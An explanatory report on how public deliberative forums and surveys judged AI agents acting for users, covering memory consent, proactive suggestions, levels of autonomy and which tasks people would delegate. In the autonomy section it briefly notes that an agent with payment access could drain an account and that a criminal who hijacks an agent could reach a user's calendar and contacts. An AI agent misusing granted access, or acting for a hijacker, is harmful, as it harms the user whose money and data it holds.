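# What deliberating publics wanted from AI agents acting on users' behalf

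## The three public exercises and how they were run

AI agents are AI systems that carry out actions for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, as well as answering questions. Since 2024, technology companies and researchers have asked panels of ordinary people how these systems should behave. Meta held a forum in five countries in October 2024. Stanford University and six companies held another in the United States and India in November 2025. Also in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research organisation, devoted the sixth round of its online Global Dialogues to agents.

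The organisers wanted to know what people thought should happen in cases like this one. A woman in Lagos tells an agent to book her a flight to Nairobi on Friday for no more than a certain price. The agent can search the airlines' websites, choose a flight, fill in her passport details and pay. Should it show her the flight before paying? Should it book an aisle seat without asking because she took one last time, or suggest a hotel she never mentioned? If it books the wrong Friday, who should bear the cost?

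### What counts as an agent

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) summarizes the 2024 forum that the lab ran with Meta. It defines an AI agent as a system that responds to a written or spoken prompt "by performing actions for you, or on your behalf". If a user asked for a flight, for example, a chatbot would list the options and leave the booking to her, while an agent could book it.

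Taken literally, that would cover a lot of older software, such as a bank's standing order, which makes a payment on its owner's behalf every month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, distinguishes many current agents from such software in *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* because they assess a new situation and take steps that nobody specified beforehand. The woman in Lagos therefore knows what she asked for but, unlike the owner of a standing order, doesn't know exactly what will be done.

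The two forums used the word "agents" somewhat differently. Meta (2024) announced the subject of its forum as "AI agents and chatbots", and some of the proposals that participants discussed concerned how an AI system converses, such as how it responds to a user's emotions, more than any action it might take. For the 2025 forum, the Stanford lab described agents as systems designed to reason, plan and act for users, which is closer to the flight example. The 2024 results about "agents" may therefore be partly about chatbots.

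The technology also changed between the exercises. In October 2024, agents that could work through a website on their own were mostly experimental, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab wrote that users had "begun to explore" them. Most people at the 2024 forum were therefore probably judging agents from a description. By late 2026, companies were selling agents that browse, shop, make bookings and write software with long stretches between human instructions.

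### How a Deliberative Poll works

Both forums used Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin, the director of the Stanford lab, devised to find out what a population would think about an issue if its members had the time and information to consider it. Organizers survey a sample of the public, have the same people study and discuss the subject, and then survey them again. An ordinary survey about agents records the first reactions of many people who have never thought about them.

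In its list of community forums, Meta describes working with the lab and polling firms to recruit a sample in each country, and helping participants with technology, an internet connection or childcare where they need it. Participants are also paid for their time, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of earlier events on the same online platform, including Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums. In those events, people were randomly assigned either to deliberate or to join a control group, which answered the same two surveys without taking part in anything in between. In the 2024 Meta forum, the two groups were balanced in demographics and attitudes toward AI, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre to which the lab belongs.

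Everyone answers the first survey, and the deliberators then receive briefing material. The best description of this step comes from a related event, Meta's November 2025 forum on AI wearables such as camera glasses. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on that forum (2026), an advisory committee vetted the material, which defined the technology, gave examples of its use and its limitations, and set out policy proposals with arguments for and against each. Participants could also watch video versions or question a chatbot that answered only from the briefing; 56.5% of the American participants used the chatbot.

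Proposals are statements that participants rate in both surveys. On AI glasses, one proposal let the glasses decide when to record, another had them ask the wearer first, and a third had them record only on the wearer's command. Some of the 2024 Meta forum's nineteen proposals offered a similar range of options. For example, an agent might remember a user's past behaviour by default, ask about it once, or leave the user to make an active choice. This format makes people choose between degrees of control, which gives designers more information than asking whether people like control. It also limits people to the options the organisers wrote.

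Participants talk by live video in small groups, which Meta says have 8 to 10 people. Software moderates the discussion by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet participants to speak, stepping in when someone is uncivil and moving the group from one proposal to the next. Many groups can meet at once because none needs a trained moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), a technical description of the platform, specifies that participants exchange viewpoints and need not reach a consensus or convince each other. At the end, participants give individual survey answers rather than a group verdict.

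Near the end of each discussion, the group writes questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a plenary session before the small groups meet again. The experts clarify disputed points, raise trade-offs that participants may have missed, and correct misinformation that came up in the discussions. In the wearables forum, the panels included experts with competing views, many of whom came from the advisory committee that had vetted the briefing. The committee's membership therefore matters, because it can influence both what participants read and the answers they hear.

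The deliberators and a control group both answer the same questions before and after the event. Suppose, hypothetically, that support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among the deliberators and from 50% to 54% among the controls. A news story between the surveys, or answering the same questions twice, could have moved both groups by four points, so the event accounts for about eight of the deliberators' twelve. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the control group's main purpose as demonstrating that any changes result from the deliberation, though the comparison tests whether they do. It measures the effect of the whole event and cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts.

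### The three exercises

| | 2024 Meta forum | Industry-Wide Forum | Global Dialogues, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2024 | November 2025 | 2025 (no exact dates in the project's summary) |
| Countries | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | India, United States | Some 70 in a typical round |
| Participants | 887, in five separate samples | 503 | More than 1,000 |
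| Control group | 1,033 | No mention in the public summaries | None in the project's description of its method |
| Format | Deliberative Poll on nineteen proposals | Deliberative Poll | One online session with open answers and voting |
| Guiding questions | How agents should offer proactive, personalised experiences; how agents and users should interact | How people should use agents; where users see the most value in them | How far people trust agents; which trade-offs they would accept |
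| Sponsors and partners | Meta; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal; Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab; Collective Intelligence Project as adviser | Collective Intelligence Project; Prolific (recruitment); Remesh (platform); developed with the Industry-Wide Forum |

"Proactive" in the first guiding question means that an agent does something the user did not request, such as sending a reminder or making a suggestion.

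Meta chose the five countries for its 2024 forum because it believed discussions about innovation had historically underrepresented their regions. Its 2023 forum on generative AI had covered Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2024, people in each country deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Because the organisers also recruited each sample independently, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab advises readers to treat the forum as five deliberations. An average across all five would not describe any actual population, and each country's result comes from about 177 people if the samples were equal in size.

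Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* gives the sample size as 887, while the lab's press release, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, gives it as "roughly 1,000". The first figure is better to use because it is more exact. The accounts also differ, more importantly, on whom the participants represent. CDDRL describes them as representative samples of the general population, but its account of the method claims representativeness only for gender. Meta describes the forum as soliciting feedback from its users. In Nigeria, for example, Meta's users are probably more comfortable with digital services than the population as a whole.

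Several companies sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum. The first four were Cohere (which builds AI models for businesses), Meta, Oracle and PayPal, as the lab announced in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later in 2025 (*DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*). The subject directly concerns some of their businesses, since an agent that orders dinner and pays for it would use services like DoorDash and PayPal. The lab was open about the commercial interest in its announcement, saying the forum would give companies foresight into what users want from agents and improve "product market fit", as well as build trust and support common industry standards.

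People outside the companies checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital-rights group) and academics from two Indian institutions, and says some of these reviewers also sat on the expert panels. Neither this summary nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports how many of the 503 participants came from each of the two countries, or mentions a control group. The wearables forum held the same month had one, so the lab may well have recruited one here too, but the two summaries don't show how much of any change in opinion came from the event.

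The two November forums are easy to confuse. Both covered India and the United States, and Meta gives the wearables forum 550 participants in a later version of its list. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab confuses them once in its wearables report, crediting the Industry-Wide Forum with a figure that the same passage lists under the wearables forum.

A Global Dialogue is much less demanding. In *Global Dialogues*, the Collective Intelligence Project describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online platform for large group conversations, with participants from Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study that Prolific published after the fifth round, gives the usual length as 30 minutes. Participants write answers to open questions in one of seven languages, the platform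 translates them, and other participants vote on them. An algorithm then uses the votes to rank the answers by how widely people agree with them.

The project also speaks of participants "deliberating", but this involves less than it does at Stanford. The project's description of its method includes no expert panel and no second survey. Some questions recur in every round, which lets the project track opinion over the months but doesn't show how discussion affects participants' views. A Global Dialogue therefore records roughly what people think when they first encounter a question, though spending half an hour reading other people's answers may also influence their responses.

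Its advantage is breadth. Prolific sets regional quotas according to world population, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it supplies about 85 participants in a round of 1,000. The quotas are firmer for regions than for countries. Banks explains that where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region may join on a first-come, first-served basis. One country can then fill most of its region's places. Everyone in the sample is also willing to do online studies, so the sample is probably more familiar with AI than the world's population as a whole.

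The project has published early findings from the sixth round in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a post that uses bookings, money transfers and negotiation as everyday examples. The post reports "more than a thousand" participants but gives no fieldwork dates or number of countries, so the figure of some 70 countries rests on Banks's account of the earlier rounds. The project wrote in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it developed the round in close partnership with the Industry-Wide Forum. It also advised the forum and passed the findings on to it. Because the two exercises shared an adviser and a set of concerns, they are likely to have asked similar questions, and agreement between their results is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected studies.

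### The forum announced for 2026

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in *People Shaping AI* that a second Industry-Wide Forum would take place later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Meta's list of forums did not include it on 5 June. The lab's announcement of a symposium for 27 July 2026, *Understanding AI Adoption*, lists only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum among its earlier events. Neither Stanford nor the companies appear to have published a date, a sample or any results by early October 2026, and Siu's brief outline is the only available description of the design.

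## Initiative: what an agent may remember, suggest and start unasked

An agent's initiative (how proactive it is) is separate from its autonomy (how much of a task it decides and completes without a human decision in between). Suppose an agent tells the woman in Lagos that her passport expires in March, suggests a hotel in Nairobi and points out a cheaper flight on Thursday, but leaves every purchase to her. It has a lot of initiative and almost no autonomy. An agent that waits for her to ask for a flight, then chooses and pays for one without consulting her, has the opposite combination.

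People who want more control over an agent could therefore want less of either. The 2024 Meta forum is the most useful source on initiative because it included a question about proactive agents. Its participants also considered memory, which an agent needs for much of its initiative, such as reminding somebody of a bill.

### Memory

Participants in the 2024 forum mostly accepted that an agent would remember things about them, but they had clearer preferences about how it should get permission. According to CDDRL, they preferred proposals that gave users an active choice over those that made memory the default or had the agent ask only once.

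If memory were on by default, the woman in Lagos would see nothing at first. The agent would note that she took an aisle seat and pick one again next time, and she would find the switch only if she looked in the settings. If the agent asked once, it would show a message on first use ("May I remember your past activity?") and her answer would cover everything afterwards. If she agreed, she would be consenting before she knew what the agent would collect. If she had to make an active choice, she might see a list of things the agent could remember, such as seats, travel dates and passport details, each off until she turned it on.

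Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that support for proposals giving users control over an AI system's memory grew in a national Deliberative Poll. The largest rise, 17.9%, was for letting users select and update their data settings. The abstract doesn't name Meta, but the topics and method match the 2024 forum, so this is almost certainly that forum's Indian sample. The figure is probably in percentage points, the unit the Stanford lab uses for such changes. The abstract doesn't give the starting level, so support could have risen, for example, from 40% to 58% or from 75% to 93%. It also doesn't report how far the control group moved.

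Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab word the overall finding on memory slightly differently. Meta reports that participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations "as long as" transparency and user controls were in place, which makes both a condition of their support. The lab writes "especially if", which suggests that many participants would have accepted memory without them.

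Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots asked its 1,545 participants about memory with and without such conditions. They rated each proposal separately and could favour several. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the forum gives the following percentages in favour before and after discussion.

| Proposal for AI chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
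| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Use other data, such as online activity | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Use other data, such as online activity, with permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
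| Prioritise standardised responses that don't rely on user data | 51.0 → 61.2 | 49.4 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 57.2 | 59.0 → 64.6 |

After discussion, support for agents' memory was 40 to 50 percentage points higher in every country if the user was told about it. Being able to see and delete the history added another three to seven points. Transparency was therefore close to a condition for support, at least in these four countries, and Meta's "as long as" describes the results better than the lab's "especially if".

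Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware of it. The figures support this, but awareness is a weak requirement, since a default setting with a clear notice would satisfy it. The 2023 proposals on past conversations didn't include a comparison between such a default and an active choice. The 2024 forum did, and its participants, who were from other countries, preferred the active choice.

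The source of the information also matters. Among Germans, 74.4% accepted a chatbot using past conversations if the user knew, but only 58.4% accepted it using data such as online activity, even with permission. This may be because users chose to share what they typed to the chatbot.

After discussion in 2023, 70.6% of Americans favoured personalisation from online activity with permission and 64.6% favoured standardised responses, so at least 35% must have favoured both. These preferences can be compatible, since a chatbot could give everyone standardised responses until a user allowed it to personalise them. The lab interprets the results similarly, saying that participants didn't mind chatbots using personal data but wanted users to allow it first.

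Existing products mix these options. MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'* describes an assistant that remembers what a user tells it to remember, such as a love of travel, but also picks up details from context. The user can delete its memories at any time, but the 2024 participants wanted a say before the assistant stored anything.

How an agent's memory is used may matter as much as whether the user permitted it. The 2023 proposals described past conversations as a way to offer "the best user experience". Companies can also use conversations to sell advertising, and Fortune (2025) called Meta's October 2025 announcement the company's first large-scale step toward making AI chats part of its core ad business. Letting an agent remember a seat preference so that it books the right seat does not mean agreeing to the use of that information for advertising.

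### Reminders and clarifying questions

CDDRL reports that participants in the 2024 forum also liked being reminded that agents can personalise their experience. Such a reminder could be a line under a suggested seat that reads "Chosen because you took an aisle seat in March. Change this", which tells the user that personalisation is on and lets her correct it. It could also be a message such as "I can give you better suggestions if you let me remember your trips", which is closer to an advertisement for the feature. CDDRL's wording fits both, but the first is more likely given the participants' general preference for transparency.

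How often such a reminder should appear is a separate question. Participants in the 2023 forum considered a similar one, how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a chatbot. Support for a notice with every response fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain, and most participants in all four countries ended up favouring a notice either at registration or periodically. There is more reason to repeat a reminder about personalisation, because an agent's memory grows with use, whereas the fact that a chatbot is a chatbot doesn't change. Still, participants who thought about constant notices evidently came to find them excessive.

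Clarifying questions were popular too. They let an agent find out what the user wants before it produces anything, by asking, for example, "Will you have luggage?" or "Does it matter if you arrive after midnight?" Approving a finished booking is a separate step, just before the agent acts. Meta classes clarifying questions as "proactive prompting", and they involve some initiative, since the user didn't ask to be questioned. But the user has already set the task, and her answers keep the agent closer to it. Support for clarifying questions is therefore weak evidence that people want an agent to bring up new subjects.

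Clarifying questions are in some tension with memory, since people want an agent to remember things partly so that they don't have to repeat themselves. A designer can reduce this tension by having the agent use what it remembers to ask shorter questions. The woman in Lagos can answer "An aisle seat again?" in a second, and she learns from it that the agent has stored her seat preference.

### Whether proactive agents are intrusive

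Participants in the 2024 surveys also said whether they agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. CDDRL lists this among the claims that lost approval, which is a little surprising given how much say participants wanted over what an agent remembers.

The two findings are compatible if participants judged proactive agents with the controls in mind. A reminder is less intrusive when a user has switched it on and can switch it off than when it comes from a system she never set up. Participants had spent the event discussing such controls, so they may have pictured a less intrusive agent in the second survey than in the first.

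Participants may also have distinguished initiative from autonomy. Serban reports that in the Indian poll, support for AI nudging users grew significantly, while views of autonomous agents became less favourable where transparency was not ensured. The same sample, given the same material, shifted in opposite directions on the two, which is the most direct evidence from these exercises that the public separates them. But people may have been objecting to secrecy rather than autonomy, since a nudge is always visible to the user, while an agent can finish a task unnoticed.

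CDDRL also gives only the direction of the change. Agreement that proactive agents are intrusive could, for example, have fallen from 70% to 60%, with most participants still holding that view at the end.

The results of Meta's forum on AI wearables are a reason for caution about initiative. After discussing the proposals, 85.5% of the 319 American participants supported glasses that record only when the wearer directs them to, up from 72.5% beforehand, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports. Only 16.0% supported glasses that record on their own initiative. Support was still below half, at 46.0%, for glasses that work out what to capture but need the wearer's permission to record it, and their average rating hardly changed during the event.

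This may be partly because glasses have to process everything around the wearer before they can propose recording any of it. Participants worried about bystanders who didn't want to be captured and about leaks of sensitive data. They were more open to glasses acting unprompted in an emergency, or to help a person with a disability who would otherwise have to keep granting permission. The percentages don't carry over to a travel agent on a phone, because it doesn't film strangers and because these Americans were less positive about AI in general than the 2024 participants. But the underlying problem still applies to some extent, because an agent has to read something, perhaps a calendar or an inbox, before it can offer useful suggestions. People can welcome a suggestion and still dislike what the agent had to read to make it.

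### Cultural tailoring

Participants in both forums on agents preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. A tailored agent might use a formal form of address when drafting an invitation to an older relative, or avoid a religious fast when planning a work dinner. To adapt to customs that the user didn't mention in her request, the agent has to learn about them some other way.

In the Industry-Wide Forum, participants in India and the United States preferred that users supply this information directly. Meta contrasts this with automatic inference from location or language, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes it as a preference for asking about norms over making assumptions. Neither gives the participants' reasons, but there are at least two possible reasons. The agent could guess wrong, since English-speaking users in Lagos include Christians and Muslims, and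 a person's location in Delhi reveals very little about whether she eats meat. Even a correct guess could be unwelcome, because it would show her that the agent had inferred her religion.

Before looking for restaurants, the agent could show the user a simple question: "Are there any dietary or religious customs I should plan around?" She could skip it, or answer and choose whether the agent should remember her answer. Majorities in all four countries at the 2023 forum supported standardised responses, but that proposal was about responses that don't rely on the user's data or online activity. Adapting only to what the user has just told the agent doesn't draw on her history, so it doesn't conflict with the 2023 result.

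People also put limits on tailoring, at least in 2023. That year's forum asked whether chatbots should draw perspectives from organisations in the user's own country. Depending on the country, between 61.3% and 70.4% agreed after discussion when the proposal excluded perspectives that conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups. Agreement was between 30.0% and 43.7% when chatbots would use these organisations regardless of their human rights records. The short summaries of the later forums contain nothing about such a limit, so "culturally tailored" in their findings isn't evidence that people approved of whatever a local majority believes.

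### Three cases

Suppose the woman in Lagos has an electricity bill due on Friday, and on Wednesday her agent shows her a reminder. The agent has started the exchange but made no decision for her. The findings nearly settle whether it should do this. Participants supported memory under the user's control, Indian support for nudging grew, and fewer people thought proactive agents were intrusive by the end. If she chose to have the agent track her bills, the reminder fits everything the 2024 participants asked for. If the agent found the bill by reading her email without her permission, the reminder is just as useful but relies on the kind of default they liked less.

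Now suppose the agent also fills in the supplier, the amount and her account number, so that she only has to press a button to pay. It still can't pay without her, but it has made several decisions she would otherwise have made, including which account to use and whether to pay the whole bill now. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum were more open to agents in financial tasks if the user approved the final action, which supports requiring her to press the button. We can't tell from their reported views whether they thought an agent should prepare a payment that nobody had requested. The closest comparison is with the glasses that choose what to capture and then ask, which gives some reason to doubt that participants would have wanted this. A cautious designer could have the reminder offer to prepare the payment, so that the woman starts the task herself.

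In the last case, the agent notices that she hasn't written to an old friend since they quarrelled two years ago, and suggests that she get in touch. It sends nothing and fills in nothing, so judged by autonomy alone, the suggestion is as harmless as the bill reminder. Many people would find it much more intrusive, because the agent has drawn a conclusion about a painful part of her life and raised it at a moment she didn't choose. Serban reports that Indian participants largely supported personalisation but were more cautious about AI's role in relationships, which suggests that approval of nudges in general doesn't cover this one. Her earlier permission to remember her messages wouldn't be enough either, since she may have given it so that the agent could find old addresses. The findings don't settle whether the agent should ever make the suggestion. A general question about "proactive"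 agents probably couldn't settle it, because it wouldn't distinguish this suggestion from a reminder about the electricity bill.

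## Autonomy: which tasks people would hand over

Autonomy becomes an issue once an agent writes to the old friend itself instead of suggesting that the user do so. If the woman in Lagos asks for a flight to Nairobi, how much should the agent do before checking with her? Would her answer change if she had asked it to move her savings?

### Levels of autonomy

The agent could handle the flight in at least four ways:

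- It lists three flights, and she books one herself.
- It chooses a flight and fills in her details, and she presses the button to pay.
- It buys the ticket and tells her straight away, while she can still cancel.
- It buys the ticket and checks her in, and she finds out only if she looks.

Its autonomy grows down the list, from giving advice to finishing the task unseen.

Researchers who build these systems often describe autonomy from the program's side instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, set out five levels according to how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. Applied to the flight, the levels look roughly like this:

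| Level | What the AI model controls | The flight to Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of some fares |
| Router | Which of several ready-made paths the program follows | The model sends her request to the flight search, not the hotel search |
| Tool call | Which ready-made function to run, and with what inputs | The model runs a search for Nairobi on Friday |
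| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | The model searches, compares, fills in the form and pays |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | The model writes its own program to deal with an airline that the developers never planned for |

An agent's position on one scale does not determine its position on the other. A multi-step agent would be at the same level in this table whether it waited for the woman's approval before paying or completed the whole booking without her seeing it. The public exercises were mostly about how many decisions the user keeps.

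Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to them, partly because mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. The language models inside most agents sometimes get things wrong, and an agent that misreads a date may book the wrong flight, then a hotel for the wrong night. Steps that look safe individually can also combine in harmful ways, and people who have ceded more control have fewer chances to notice.

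The access an agent needs adds to the danger. To buy things, it needs a bank account or card, and it could use that access to drain the account. It may also need the user's calendar and contacts, so a criminal who hijacks it can reach all of them at once. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own because of these risks, but companies have since begun to sell agents that shop.

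Mitchell and colleagues accept that a more autonomous agent can also help with more kinds of task and save more time, and they favour semi-autonomous systems over having no agents at all. They object to the top level of autonomy, where they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. Their argument, based on a review of research and product descriptions, gives good reason to expect risk to rise with autonomy. But they didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so they can't say how steeply the risk rises.

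The task also matters. An agent that writes its own code to sort holiday photos could easily do less damage than a much simpler program with permission to make one large bank transfer. The stakes of the task were central when people at the Industry-Wide Forum considered what agents should do.

### Low-risk and high-risk tasks

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta adds that they supported agents for repetitive tasks, and calls the medical and financial tasks that worried them "complex" and "high-risk". Neither organisation gives percentages or the wording of the proposals, so "caution" could mean anything from an even split to nearly everyone being opposed.

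"Repetitive" and "low-risk" often go together, but not always. Paying the rent is repetitive, but a payment to the wrong account could leave somebody in serious trouble. Choosing a birthday card for a colleague is neither repetitive nor risky. "Medical" is also broad, since it could include both booking a dental check-up and changing the dose of a heart drug. Meta's wording suggests that participants were worried about tasks like changing the dose. If so, a company that kept its agents away from everything medical would be more cautious than these participants wanted.

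Final approval by the user and privacy safeguards made participants more open to giving agents both medical and financial tasks. Meta describes this as openness to "agent autonomy", which is slightly misleading because an approval step reduces the agent's autonomy. If the woman in Lagos will let an agent prepare a bank transfer provided that she confirms it, she is accepting the second arrangement in the list above and may still reject the fourth. A rule that the agent must delete her bank statements after use protects her data but leaves the agent just as free to act. The lab and Meta report the two kinds of safeguard together, so it isn't clear how many participants would have accepted an agent that handled money without asking, even with strict privacy rules.

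The lab also presents these views as provisional, writing that participants "currently" favour low-risk tasks and tying their priorities to an early phase of agent adoption. That seems right. Many participants had probably never used an agent for anything important, and a few years of reliable bookings, or one widely reported theft, could change their minds.

### What people said they already did

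Participants in the sixth round of the Global Dialogues were asked how they already used AI. The round took place in August 2025 with 1,032 people, according to the appendix to *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that a majority used AI tools every day for work or personal tasks, but just over 5% had used them for civic or community organising. It describes financial delegation as "nearly nonexistent".

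This fits the forum participants' caution about money, but reluctance is only one possible explanation. In August 2025, most people probably didn't have an agent that could move their money. These results don't distinguish someone who would never let an agent pay her bills from someone who would, but whose bank doesn't offer one.

Daily use was higher among people aged 18 to 35 (53%) than among older adults (42%), and higher in cities (53%) than in rural areas (38%). These figures are a little hard to reconcile with daily use by a majority overall, which would require nearly three quarters of the sample to be 35 or younger. That is possible, since these samples are young (67% of participants in the ninth round were under 35), but the percentages may instead refer to something narrower, such as personal use alone.

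These figures measure the use of AI tools in general, including asking a chatbot a question, so they don't show that young people or city dwellers delegate more. The gap between town and country may also be wider than the figures suggest, because the rural participants were all people who do online studies.

The consultancy EY reported very different findings on delegation. Its *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets, of whom 16% said they had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. Some 11% said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention, and 10% had used an agent to buy products.

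Delegation may have grown between the two surveys, but the wording of the question may explain much of the gap between "nearly nonexistent" and 11%. A person whose banking app automatically moves small sums into savings might say that AI manages her finances, even if she has never used an agent. EY also reports that 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, which seems high for a sample spread over so many countries. Some people may have been thinking of ordinary driver assistance. EY sells advice to companies that are adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in saying that delegation is already happening, and its figures are best treated as rough estimates.

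### Whether risk explains the pattern

The forum's results suggest that people hand over a task if little can go wrong. A survey of Americans offers a way to check this against a much longer list of tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 adults about 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings.

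For each task, the main question was how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answers ran from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). The averages were as follows:

| Area of life | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
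| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Some of this fits the simple rule. Travel is at the top, and the two health areas are in the lower half. But risk can't be the only thing people care about. Personal finance is almost level with household management, although a mistake with somebody's savings usually does more harm than a badly chosen recipe. Creative work is lower than either, even though a disappointing poem does very little harm.

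People also disagreed a good deal about finance, which the average doesn't show. In 17.0% of the ratings, people wanted AI to do the entire financial task, and in 18.7% they wanted it to do none of it. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the tasks, since each person rated only one and some are much more delicate than others. Wheeler and colleagues chose not to compare individual tasks statistically because each had fewer than 60 ratings on average.

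They also looked at what distinguished people who wanted to delegate more. Respondents rated, among other things, how much they trusted an AI agent with the task, how worried they were about their data, and whether they feared life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the activity for them. They used a regression to estimate how each rating was associated with the amount of automation people wanted, holding the other ratings constant and accounting for each person answering nine times.

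Trust had by far the strongest association with how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 0.47 more points on the 0–4 automation scale, which makes the difference between no trust and complete trust about 1.9 points, more than twice the gap between travel and mental health. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money.

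The link between trust and willingness to delegate is less informative than it looks, because trusting an agent to complete a task is close to being willing to let the agent do it. People's answers about trust may also reflect risk. If a mistake with a medicine would be dangerous, people are likely to demand more of an agent before they say they trust it.

The fear of losing fulfilment has little to do with the agent's competence. Someone who enjoys spending an evening planning a trip may not want an agent to do it in ten seconds, however good the result. People wanted 0.08 points less automation for each extra point of worry, so the most worried wanted about 0.3 points less than the least worried. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it remained in a second analysis that treated the answers as ordered categories.

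Privacy concern had no independent association with how much people wanted to delegate. The estimate was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043, so any effect remaining after the adjustments was probably tiny. This is hard to reconcile with the Industry-Wide Forum, whose participants became more open to risky tasks when privacy safeguards were in place.

The two results are easier to reconcile given what the regression held constant. Suppose that a man doesn't trust an agent with his tax return because he thinks it will leak his income. His worry about privacy makes him delegate less by lowering his trust, so an analysis that compares people with equal trust won't pick up this effect. The regression also adjusted for the average level of automation in each area and task, so differences between areas couldn't contribute to the estimate, even though privacy concerns were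 greatest in finance and mental health, at 3.32 on a five-point scale. Among people considering the same task with the same trust in the agent, those who worried more about privacy didn't want to delegate noticeably less, but this doesn't mean that privacy is unimportant to them.

The same adjustment limits what the result on fulfilment can explain. Fulfilment helps explain why one person would delegate a task that another would keep, but not, by itself, why creative work as a whole ranked so low.

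The study had no rating of how badly each task could go wrong, so it couldn't test risk directly. The closest measures were ratings of how much a task's results affected the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much the activity affected the well-being of people they cared about. Neither was independently associated with automation. This is only weak evidence against risk as the main explanation, because a task can be important without being dangerous. For example, a holiday can matter a great deal to a family even though a mediocre hotel would do them little harm.

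Respondents also described in their own words how they wanted AI to do the task. Wheeler and colleagues found requests for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the answers and requests for AI to carry out the task itself in 48.0%. About a quarter contained both. The mix varied a lot by task. People asked AI to do the work in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, but they asked for help or collaboration in 91.9% of answers about support in emotional distress. These percentages exclude people who wanted no AI at all.

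Many people, then, may want to delegate part of a task and keep the rest. A patient could let an agent find a free appointment and rearrange her week around it, and still want to discuss her symptoms with a doctor. Both jobs are "medical", which is another reason to be careful with the forum's broad categories. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", with AI doing much of the work while humans keep some control. The quotations they give support this, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say. Others may have taken it for granted or not thought about it.

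EY's survey contains another exception to the simple rule. Thirty percent of respondents preferred a home security system that locks the doors and notifies the authorities by itself, compared with 21% who preferred an assistant that books doctor's appointments automatically. A false call to the police is arguably worse than an inconvenient appointment, but people may accept more autonomy when waiting for their approval would defeat the purpose, as it could during a break-in.

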